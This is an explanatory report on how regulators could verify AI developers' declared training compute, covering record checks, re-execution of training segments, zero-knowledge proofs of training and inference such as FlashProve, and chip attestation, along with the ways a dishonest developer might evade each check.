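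Generating synthetic data can use almost any amount of compute. With a model of 10^12 parameters, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would generate about 15 trillion tokens. A developer could account for that compute by saying that it generated this much text and discarded nine tenths of it. The legal total under the Commission's guidelines, which count discarded private samples, would then rise to 1.5 × 10^26. It would stay at 1.2 × 10^26 under the definition that Erben and colleagues proposed, which excludes the generation of reusable synthetic data. The evaluator would need to see at least a sample of the discarded text to know whether it existed.

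A dishonest developer could use any of these explanations as cover. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate declared work, such as claiming to have run the same job more often than it really ran, or submitting code full of computations that the chips never performed. Evaluators can catch the first by searching for near-identical jobs, but Baker and colleagues consider padded code the harder problem.

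A developer that wants to stay below a legal compute threshold has a reason not to inflate its declared training run, because doing so raises the total that counts toward the threshold. It could more safely hide compute among activities that use chips but do not count, such as exploratory research and tests of finished models. An evaluator should therefore examine these excluded categories at least as closely as the training run itself.

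### Which records someone else can confirm

Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to keep careful internal accounts of its compute because compute is expensive. They recommend that developers record how they allocated the cluster to each phase of training, the utilisation they measured, how long training took and the model's architecture. Several of these records would reveal an honest mistake, such as a forgotten job.

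Fraud is a different matter. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's figures with one another would not detect fraudulent reporting, because all the figures come from the developer. Someone who invents a training run can choose numbers of parameters and tokens that match the invented chip-hours. Records are stronger evidence when a party with different interests holds its own copy:

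| Record | What it helps establish | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase invoices | Number and type of chips | The chip supplier |
| Invoices for rented machines | Chip-hours rented | The cloud provider, if it is independent of the developer |
| Electricity bills | Whether the chips were running | The utility |
| Scheduler logs | Which jobs ran, when and on how many chips | Nobody, if the developer runs the cluster |
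| Utilisation logs | Operations executed per chip-hour | Nobody, if the developer runs the cluster |
| Parameters and architecture | Operations per training token | The evaluator, if it can examine the model |
| Number of training tokens | Size of the declared run | Usually nobody |
| Purpose of each job | Whether the compute counts towards the legal total | Usually nobody |

Invoices are fairly reliable records of chip purchases. A supplier wants payment for every chip, so it ordinarily has no reason to understate a sale, and a false invoice would also have to pass a financial audit. But invoices do not show whether the chips went into the declared cluster or how they were used there, and a developer can leave out invoices addressed to a subsidiary. The evaluator should ask the supplier for a list of all sales to the corporate group instead of checking only the invoices the developer provides.

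Evaluators can check chip-hours against electricity bills. If the 67,000 chips drew 100 MW for 90 days, the site should have used about 216 gigawatt-hours, and a much smaller bill would suggest that many chips were idle. EU law already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, and Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator use such data to make its own estimate of chip-hours. That estimate is independent of the developer only if the energy data come from the utility.

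Electricity use is a less precise guide to the number of operations. *FLOP around and find out*, a forum post, tests ways to estimate FLOP from power and activity readings on two Nvidia V100 chips, an old design. The best version had a median error of 10.4 percent on ordinary training jobs. On jobs designed to deceive it, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. Even a 10.4 percent error would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example, twice the EU threshold. The results may not carry over to a cluster of 67,000 modern chips.

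A developer can falsify logs more easily if it holds the only copy. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Averages are enough to calculate the compute of a declared run. But an evaluator can't tell from an average of 40 percent utilisation over 90 days whether all the chips worked on the declared run or 3,200 of them spent that time on something else. To look for undeclared work, an evaluator needs at least the records for each job, and should be free to examine the full logs of a sample of chips it chooses.

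Evaluators can roughly check the number of training tokens by testing the model. Researchers have found that language models improve fairly predictably with more parameters, data and compute, a pattern described by scaling laws. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use a model's test results to estimate its training compute, for example in spot checks of models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. The estimate doesn't depend on the developer's logs. However, training methods keep improving, so a surprisingly capable model may have been trained with more compute than its developer declared, or just with better methods.

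The guidelines do not require developers to submit calculations by both methods, so the Commission may have to ask for the second set of figures. It has had the power to request information and impose fines since August 2, 2026. It can demand the scheduler logs behind a reported total, but if the developer runs its own cluster, those logs still come from the developer.

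## Repeating parts of a training run

An evaluator can test a developer's records by repeating some of the recorded work, a technique called re-execution. Training is a calculation, so the same starting weights, data and code should give nearly the same result on any suitable machine. If repeating part of the run gives a substantially different result from the one recorded, the records are wrong. Re-execution can confirm facts that the evaluator would otherwise have to trust the developer to report, such as the number of training tokens.

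The idea comes from disputes over stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a model's owner to prove ownership against a thief who has only the final weights. The owner can produce the checkpoints saved during training and the data used between them, and a court's expert can repeat a few of the training steps to check them. Jia and colleagues argue that constructing a plausible history backwards from the final weights would take a thief at least as much computation as honest training.

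Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the method for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. A developer hiding a forbidden run is a harder opponent than a thief, who does not know how the owner trained the model and wants to spend less than the owner did. The developer knows the true training history and may be willing to pay for the computation twice. Shavit left a provably secure and efficient test against such a developer as an open problem.

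### The procedure

The most obvious check is to repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a government that audited this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

The repeat would also drift away from the original. Jia and colleagues retrained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The result was about 96 percent as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. When they repeated single steps from saved checkpoints, the difference was about 0.1 percent of that distance. Evaluators therefore repeat short pieces:

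1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the code, the settings, the random seeds and the exact order of the data. The stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment.
2. The developer gives the evaluator a commitment to each of these items. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that conceals the contents but changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of them.
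3. The evaluator picks segments at random, after the developer has made the commitments.
4. The developer loads the files for those segments onto a machine that both sides trust, and the machine checks them against the commitments.
5. The machine repeats each segment and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

Shavit suggests that developers commit to the data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights will result. This makes it much harder to design a false training history that ends with the actual final weights.

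The first checkpoint needs its own test, because a developer could start the record from a model it had already trained and claim that the weights were random. Jia and colleagues used a statistical test for randomness, which detected training after seven steps on average for ResNet-20 and after one step for the larger ResNet-50. Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose to stop a careful forger, and prefer to generate the starting weights from a seed that the evaluator can check.

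Jia and colleagues repeated the training segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, where they expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see. Picking segments at random instead would let the evaluator calculate the chance of detection.

### How many segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the evaluator repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

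1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the segments are false, k random picks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. If 1 percent are false, 300 picks all miss them with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The evaluator therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment.

The number of picks depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. For the 90-day run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example, divided into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each, the figures are:

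| Share of segments that are false | Picks for a 95 percent chance of detection | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 30 percent |

Repeating 3 percent of the run takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A trusted cluster of about 2,000 chips of the same type, working as efficiently as the original 67,000, would need about 90 days. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 percent increase in training compute much more readily than a 20 percent increase.

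Shorter segments reduce the computation the evaluator has to repeat, because the number of segments it checks stays the same. If the run had only 1,000 segments, checking 300 would mean repeating 30 percent of it. But shorter segments require more checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 10^12 parameters fill 2 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 20 petabytes. The developer also has to keep the optimizer state (the running averages that many training programs use to adjust the weights), which can take up more space than the weights.

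The formula holds only if a false segment always fails when the machine repeats it. If the comparison exposes only half of the false segments it tests, 300 picks give a 78 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent. A developer that falsified just one segment out of 10,000 would have a 97 percent chance of escaping detection in 300 picks, even if the comparison were perfect.

### Work outside the record

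Re-execution covers only the segments on the developer's list. In the earlier example of undeclared reinforcement learning on rented machines, every declared segment is genuine, so f is zero and the evaluator has no chance of finding a false segment, even by repeating the entire declared run.

If the extra training changed the released model, its weights would no longer match the last checkpoint in the record. The evaluator could tell from the mismatch that something happened after the declared run, but not how much computation it took. Secretly training a separate model would not create this mismatch.

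Shavit therefore combines re-execution with a directory of chip owners, which an international group of governments would compile by tracking chips from the factory to the buyer. Shavit also encourages companies to voluntarily publish commitments to their large runs, but concedes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else.

Re-execution can do more to limit undeclared work on machines that the evaluator already knows about. Scher and Thiergart include it in compute accounting as a way to check that declared jobs are real. Code padded with useless operations is still a problem, because a repeated segment produces the same weights whether or not the original chips performed those operations. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to defeat re-execution as an open research problem.

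### Small numerical differences between chips

Two chips can follow the same instructions and still produce slightly different results. Computers store decimal numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. AI chips split large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different designs split them differently. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences grow.

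In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained ResNet-50 on three types of Nvidia GPU, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti, using the same software, data order and random seed. The three resulting models differed, with accuracies from 89.9 to 90.7 percent.

An honest repeat of a training run may not match the original exactly, so a verifier can allow a tolerance. Jia and colleagues set it above the error of an honest repeat, so that honest developers pass, and below the distance between two unrelated models, to make forgery harder. Later researchers showed that some early schemes accepted false records.

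Srivastava and colleagues responded by making the repeat exact, so that the evaluator needs no tolerance. The developer trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results of each layer of the model to 32 bits. Differences between chips begin in the last digits, so the rounding usually removes them. Occasionally two chips get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the evaluator copies those choices where needed.

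Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. In both cases, the auditor's weights were identical to the developer's for every pairing of the three chip designs. With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

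In this scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run, and each side keeps commitments to its checkpoints. If the final results differ, they compare their middle checkpoints, then the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, they find the first disputed segment in about 14 comparisons, and a judge needs to examine only that segment.

The size of the record of rounding choices is the main obstacle to using the method on a large run. For GPT-2, the record took up about 20 megabytes per training step after compression, or about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 2 × 10^13 tokens in the earlier example would need about 800 petabytes, and a larger model would need more because it makes more rounding choices per token. Nearly all of this record is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step out of tens or hundreds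 of millions. But nobody knows in advance which values will need correcting.

An auditor with the same type of chip may not need the record, because Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly got identical results on a single chip design. But they left distributed training, which spreads the work over many chips, to future research. A cluster of 67,000 chips also has to combine results across a network, so the order of additions has more chances to vary.

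### Proving which data the developer used

Choi and colleagues kept the tolerance but made false records harder to construct. Earlier forgers had chosen starting weights close to the final model they wanted, or made up training examples that pushed the weights in a useful direction. Their method derives both the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one bit of the data then changes the whole order, so a forger can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it reaches that example.

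They also found a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than at predicting similar text it has never seen. If the developer used the declared data, this advantage should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the segment containing that data. The evaluator can measure it with forward passes on a small sample of the text, without repeating any training.

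In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With a 1 percent sample of the data, the new tests cost 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any repeated segments. The researchers then simulated four kinds of false record:

| False record | How they simulated it | What exposed it |
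|---|---|---|
| Two runs presented as one | Switched to a second run after the ninth checkpoint | A sudden large change in the weights, and no trace of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints | Blended two real checkpoints in different proportions | The memorisation test |
| Undeclared extra data | Added 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent of computer code, to one segment | A large weight change, then repeating the segment |
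| Declared data left out | Omitted 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data | The memorisation test, which flags segments to repeat |

Extra data is the most worrying case for an evaluator checking that a developer did not use prohibited material. The memorisation test can't find it, because the evaluator doesn't know what text to test. If the developer adds data throughout the run, repeating a few random segments will probably reveal it. Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, so the method can't yet find copyright violations or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

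The results are promising, but Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics and do not claim to have tried every attack. Srivastava and colleagues object that the low-compute test depends on temporary memorisation, which models may not always show. Choi and colleagues found that this memorisation was clearer in larger models, including published ones with up to a billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training.

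The experiments were also very small. By the 6 × P × D formula, the main run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the declared run in the earlier example used about 18 million times as much. Evaluators do not know how often the tests would reject an honest developer or accept a dishonest one on a run that large.

### Re-checking model outputs

Choi and colleagues' method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit to data that the model has not written yet. The evaluator can instead check afterwards that the model wrote the data. The same check would help test a developer's claim to have spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP generating 15 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

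To check an output, the evaluator needs the weights, the prompt, the recorded text and the random seed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program uses a random number to choose one. With the same seed, a repeat should produce the same token. But if the random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens, a tiny numerical difference can change the choice, and all the text after it may be different.

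The evaluator can avoid this by feeding the recorded text through the model instead of generating it again. A single forward pass gives the probabilities at every position, so the evaluator can check whether the seed would have produced each recorded token. A genuine record should contain a few near misses, but frequent large mismatches would suggest that someone edited the text or generated it with a different model. Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling numerical differences here too.

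Checking outputs takes much less compute than repeating training because the pieces are smaller. For a model with 10^12 parameters, checking 300 random documents of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute needed to repeat the 300 training segments. If 1 percent of the documents were false, the chance of finding at least one would also be 95 percent.

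The evaluator still has to know that the developer did not make up the list of documents afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the evaluator could compare the list with those fingerprints. Even a genuine document shows only that the model could have written it as recorded, not how many times the chips did the computation.

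### Who runs the trusted machine

If the developer and the evaluator distrust each other, neither one's own machine is suitable for repeating the training. A dishonest developer could program its machine to return the expected checkpoint without repeating any training. If the evaluator owned the machine, the developer would have to hand over its weights, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets.

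Shavit proposes a neutral cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or the developer and the evaluator could oversee it jointly. The evaluator supplies the commitments and the developer supplies the files. The cluster checks that the files match the commitments, repeats the chosen segments and reports only whether the developer passed. The confidential files therefore have to leave the developer's machines, but the evaluator never sees them.

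Such clusters would be hard to provide. Shavit thinks each type of training chip may need its own, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say that small clusters both sides can physically secure still need to be built. Someone also has to inspect the trusted cluster, although a site with 2,000 chips is easier to inspect than one with 67,000. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster, but Shavit judged in 2023 that they were too inefficient for large training runs.

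Without a neutral cluster, the developer has to reveal more. Choi and colleagues assume that the evaluator can see the data, weights and code and will keep them secure. Srivastava and colleagues' scheme requires the developer to share its weights with the auditor. Jia and colleagues let the developer withhold private data until the evaluator asks for particular steps, but the disclosures can accumulate. They trained image classifiers with 200 passes over the same data, in different orders. If the evaluator repeated a random 1 percent of each pass, it would see about 87 percent of the dataset by the end. For a language model trained with only one pass over its data, it would see just 1 percent.

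Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the amount of computation the evaluator must do. The developer repeats a chosen segment on its own cluster and saves checkpoints at shorter intervals. The evaluator then picks one of the shorter pieces between checkpoints, and they repeat this until a piece is small enough for the evaluator to rerun. But no piece can be shorter than one training step, and the evaluator's machine still needs enough memory for the whole model.

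An evaluator looking only for honest mistakes needs much less protection. The developer's staff could repeat the chosen segments on their own cluster while the evaluator watched from the office, and a wrong dataset or a missing stage of training would show up as a mismatch in the weights.

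## Cryptographic proof of training and of model identity

A zero-knowledge proof could let an evaluator check a computation without a trusted machine and without seeing the developer's secrets. The developer produces a file, and the evaluator runs a program that accepts or rejects it. If the program accepts it, the evaluator can be almost certain that a particular statement about the computation is true, but learns nothing else about the information behind that statement.

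### A small example

Suppose Ana claims that she has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Ben wants to check this, but Ana doesn't want to show him her colouring. The map has 20 borders.

1. Ana secretly shuffles the colours, for example by turning every red country blue, every blue one green and every green one red. She gives Ben a commitment to the new colour of each country.
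2. Ben picks a border at random.
3. Ana reveals the colours on either side of it. Ben checks that they fit the commitments and differ from each other.

If Ana has no valid colouring, at least one border will fail, so Ben has at least a 1 in 20 chance of catching her. They repeat the exchange with a fresh shuffle each time. After 300 rounds, a false claim has at most a 0.95^300 chance of going undetected, about one in five million. Ben still knows nothing about the colouring, because he sees only two different colours in a random order each time.

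Ana can also do this without Ben, because modern proof systems calculate the "random" picks from the commitments. The whole exchange then becomes one file that anyone can check later.

A training run consists of many small calculations, each of which must agree with those connected to it. The developer would prove cryptographically that training on data with a given fingerprint, by a given procedure, produces weights with a given fingerprint. The data and weights would stay on the developer's machines, so verification would not require the neutral cluster needed for re-execution.

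### What researchers have proved so far

The obstacle to cryptographic proof is the amount of computation it takes, since each multiplication in the model becomes many operations in the proof. Proof systems also need exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so researchers have usually converted the model to whole numbers first. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

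*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Peigné and colleagues, in their survey of earlier systems, describe it as working on image networks with tens of millions of parameters. The largest model they list in a proof of training has 13 billion parameters, but that system, VeriLoRA, proved only one step of fine-tuning, in which a small add-on to the model changes and the rest stays fixed. That step took about 250 seconds to prove on an Nvidia A100 chip. A large training run might have 100,000 steps, each changing the whole model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a later system for proving language-model training, may have surpassed these results.

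*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that developers can fold the proofs of separate training steps into one certificate for the whole run. The evaluator then has less to check, but the developer still has to prove every step. The paper also describes a proof that takes less computation and shows only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. This proof takes no more computation for a long training run than for a short one, but it can't show how much compute the run used.

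Baker and colleagues estimated that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, the 67,000 chips in the earlier example would need more than 120,000 years to prove their 90-day run. Baker and colleagues also expected that developers could not keep their model designs confidential. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that this is because the public program that checks the proof normally contains the training procedure.

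Peigné and colleagues accept that these judgements are accurate for existing systems. They argue that a different design could avoid both problems.

### Combining proofs with sampling and network records

The design applies only to the pre-training (the long initial run) of dense models. The developer first writes a specification of one complete training step, including the model's architecture, the number formats and the order of the data. Before training starts, it publishes commitments to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification stays private, although outsiders could infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

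During training, the chips compute fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the fingerprints in a chain where each entry depends on the one before. The evaluator signs off on a section of the chain before choosing what to check in it, so the developer can't rewrite the record to suit the evaluator's choices.

All of these commitments come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The design therefore also needs observations from the cluster, taken either by a network tap that the evaluator installs or by network cards that can prove what software they are running. The tap or card fingerprints the data passing between machines, and these fingerprints must match the developer's commitments. The evaluator can check the proofs remotely, but someone has to install the tap on site or trust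 the card's manufacturer.

When the evaluator challenges a step, the developer reloads the stored weights and repeats the step on its own chips. A proof program then checks the results against the commitments and verifies a random sample of the arithmetic, including the way the chips rounded. The sample is 4,605 entries for most of the large tables of numbers in a step. By the same formula as for re-execution, the chance that the sample misses every wrong entry in a table is about 10^-20 if 1 percent of the entries are wrong, but 63 percent if only 0.01 percent are wrong.

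The design has three types of proof:

| Proof | What the developer does | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis proof | Runs one full step from the committed starting weights, on data that the evaluator picks at random from the committed dataset | The specification matches a calculation that the developer's chips really performed |
| In-training step proof | Proves chosen operations from a step that the evaluator picks, during the run or afterwards | Those operations agree with the commitments and, where data crossed the network, with the network record |
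| Ex-ante attestation | Commits to a limit before training, and adds to a running total in each step proof | The declared run stayed within the limit |

The attestation is most useful for legal thresholds, because the limit can be a total number of FLOP. A developer could also commit to no reinforcement learning phase, or to a cap on the share of training data that a public classifier flags.

Peigné and colleagues consider how a developer might understate its compute in this scheme. A model with wider layers than the specification allows would not fit the committed starting weights, and extra layers would break the chain of commitments. Random checks of the inputs would turn up undeclared data. Seven checks have a 99 percent chance of exposing a developer that trained on twice the declared data, and 49 checks have the same chance if the excess is 10 percent. The evaluator could detect extra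 steps by using the tap to count data exchanges between the machines, which occur at every step. Checking a compute claim in this way would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run.

The running total covers only the run that the developer declared. In the earlier example of undeclared reinforcement learning on rented machines, the total would stop at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, because those machines have no tap and no chain of commitments. The tap also doesn't capture traffic between chips inside the same server, so it would miss any job small enough to fit in one server.

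### How much it would cost

Peigné and colleagues estimate the costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight chips |
| Fingerprinting intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
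| Answering about 10,600 challenges | 0.33% | Estimate |

Peigné and colleagues estimate the total overhead at about 2 to 10 percent, which they call single-digit. Nobody has measured it on a large cluster. Large runs usually split the work of each layer among the chips in a server, which then have to exchange data. Existing ways to make that exchange exactly repeatable lose 64 to 89 percent of its bandwidth. Peigné and colleagues think new software could avoid most of this loss, but it doesn't exist yet. They also warn that the proving speed they assume may be optimistic.

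The proofs are a small part of the estimated cost because the evaluator requests few large ones. Proving a full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000, so the estimate includes only ten such proofs. Most of the other challenges check a single operation and cost about $12 each. Proving all 100,000 steps in full would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

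This explains much of the gap between the single-digit estimate and the 500,000-fold overhead that Baker and colleagues reported. Peigné and colleagues replace most of the proof with random samples and an outside witness, but they do not make it practical to prove an entire run. Their method is a reasonable compromise for an evaluator who can get a tap installed, but less useful to one with no access to the cluster.

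### The timetable and the open problems

Peigné and colleagues published the design in June 2026 and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They expect chips built specially for verification to take six to ten years. Their estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems.

They consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest problem. Researchers have proved backward passes on whole-number versions of models, but nobody has proved one for a full language model with the rounding that chips use. The target is modest, a model with at least a million parameters, but failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Two other problems are critical. The backward pass through the model's attention layers takes 23 to 82 percent longer when it has to be exactly repeatable, and the goal is under 5 percent. Evaluators also need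 a fixed way to match the data on the network with the numbers in the calculation, because the format depends on software settings.

Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's might contain 100 to 1,000 such faults. These would cause some checks to fail even when the developer is honest, and a dishonest developer could blame deliberate changes on them. Peigné and colleagues leave open how to tell hardware faults from deliberate changes.

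The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. Peigné and colleagues say these could be added without a new design, but acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier. Even a finished version of the basic design would therefore cover only part of the training that many leading developers do.

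### FlashProve and the identity of a model

Proofs about a model's answers are much further along. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype for proving that a model with particular weights produced a particular answer. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone who has the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

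Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, gives the model's size as 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

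Producing the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running models. One Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with processing prompts. Generating an answer takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for long answers.

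Proving times have still fallen quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds of chip time, although the two tests may have used different hardware. This is some evidence that the 500,000-fold figure is not permanent. But if proving training also took 72 times the original work, the 90-day run in the example would still take almost 18 years to prove on its own cluster.

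FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only on mixture-of-experts models, which the training design leaves out. It keeps the weights secret but not the architecture. It proves a whole-number version of the model that picks its answers without randomness, while commercial services normally use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 answers from ordinary decimal arithmetic with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

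### Linking the model tested to the model served

A FlashProve proof shows which weights produced an answer, but not what data or how much compute the developer used to train them. It also doesn't confirm the model's effective size. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills much of a nominally large model with weights that do no useful work. An evaluator therefore can't safely use the parameter count from such a proof as P in the 6 × P × D formula.

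The proof is still useful to an evaluator who has tested a model and needs to know whether the public is getting the same one. The evaluator asks for proofs during the tests and records the commitment they match. After release, proofs for the public service's answers should match the same commitment. If the developer has fine-tuned the model since the tests, even slightly, the weights will differ and the proofs will fail. This would help detect a developer that gives testers a tamer version than it releases.

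The developer must not be able to tell which answers someone will check. If it attached proofs only to the evaluator's questions, it could serve a different model to everyone else. The evaluator could send questions through ordinary customer accounts, or the developer could commit to every answer and then prove a random sample. Song suggests proving about 1 percent of answers. At FlashProve's average ratio of 72, this would add work equal to about 72 percent of the original prompt processing.

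Two services can run the same weights and still behave differently, because many services add hidden instructions to the user's question or filter the answer. Song notes that FlashProve does not cover hidden instructions. A developer could therefore test a model with strict instructions and serve it with looser ones without changing the commitment to the weights.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, includes hidden instructions in its commitment and works with ordinary decimal arithmetic. It checks only random samples to save work, and at its default settings it can accept an answer even when just under half of the computation was wrong. Song, an independent researcher, has demonstrated the system mainly on small models. For one with 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took about 100 times as long as producing the answer.

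UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. In principle, an evaluator could combine FlashProve with a proof of training to trace a public answer back to a declared training run. The developer would have to link the last commitment in the training record to the one FlashProve uses. There is currently no such link, because developers fine-tune a model after pre-training and often compress it before serving it, and they would have to prove each of these changes. Anthropic's own test, for example, used a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight.

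## Hardware that reports on its own use: chip attestation and monitoring devices

The network cards and taps in the cryptographic design are examples of a wider approach, in which chip makers can build reporting features into their hardware and evaluators can add their own devices to existing data centres. A built-in feature is present wherever the chip is used, but the party under examination holds the chip. Evaluators can keep ownership of an added device, though it reports only on the site where it is installed.

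### How a chip attests to itself

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. It takes four steps:

1. **Key.** During manufacture, the maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.
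2. **Measurement.** When the chip starts, a small protected part of it computes fingerprints of its settings and its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.
3. **Signature.** The evaluator sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprints. The operator therefore can't pass off an old report as a new one.
4. **Check.** The evaluator uses the certificate to confirm that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate. The evaluator then compares the fingerprints with the maker's published values for approved firmware.

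Nvidia's H100 and its successors can produce such reports. The server's CPU can often produce one too, covering the software environment that controls the AI chip. Together, the two reports can show that a genuine H100 with approved firmware is controlled by a program with a known fingerprint. If the evaluator has read that program and knows that it logs its training steps accurately, the log becomes much harder to fake.

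Attestation reports do not include a count of operations or a description of the training data. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, monitoring based on a chip's own activity counters would need tamper-resistant ways to read them and attested monitoring software, neither of which exists yet. An evaluator checking a claim of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can therefore use attestation to confirm which chips took part and what software they started with, but must get the operation count from another source.

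Attestation also provides no information about chips that do not report. Suppose a developer has 70,000 chips and sends reports from 67,000. Every report passes, but the evaluator cannot tell from them that the other 3,000 exist. Those chips could perform almost 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. The evaluator needs an independent list of the developer's chips, such as the supplier's sales records, to notice the gap.

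### The operator holds the machine

Chip makers developed attestation mainly for customers who rent computers in somebody else's data centre. These customers worry about hackers, other tenants of the same machine and curious staff.

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted signing keys from current server processors and used them to forge attestation reports that passed the normal checks. Some of this work also undermined the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

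That is a reasonable answer for a customer of a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own servers. But in verification, the operator guarding the building may have a reason to cheat. If it extracted a chip's key, it could use another computer to issue valid reports in that chip's name. The chipmaker could revoke the chip's certificate, but only after learning that the key had been extracted.

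Attestation is still useful against less determined misreporting, though it is much weaker against a hostile state. An engineer who forgets to declare a group of chips will not have forged the chips' reports, and a developer that answers questions selectively may be unwilling to commit a technical fraud that several employees would know about.

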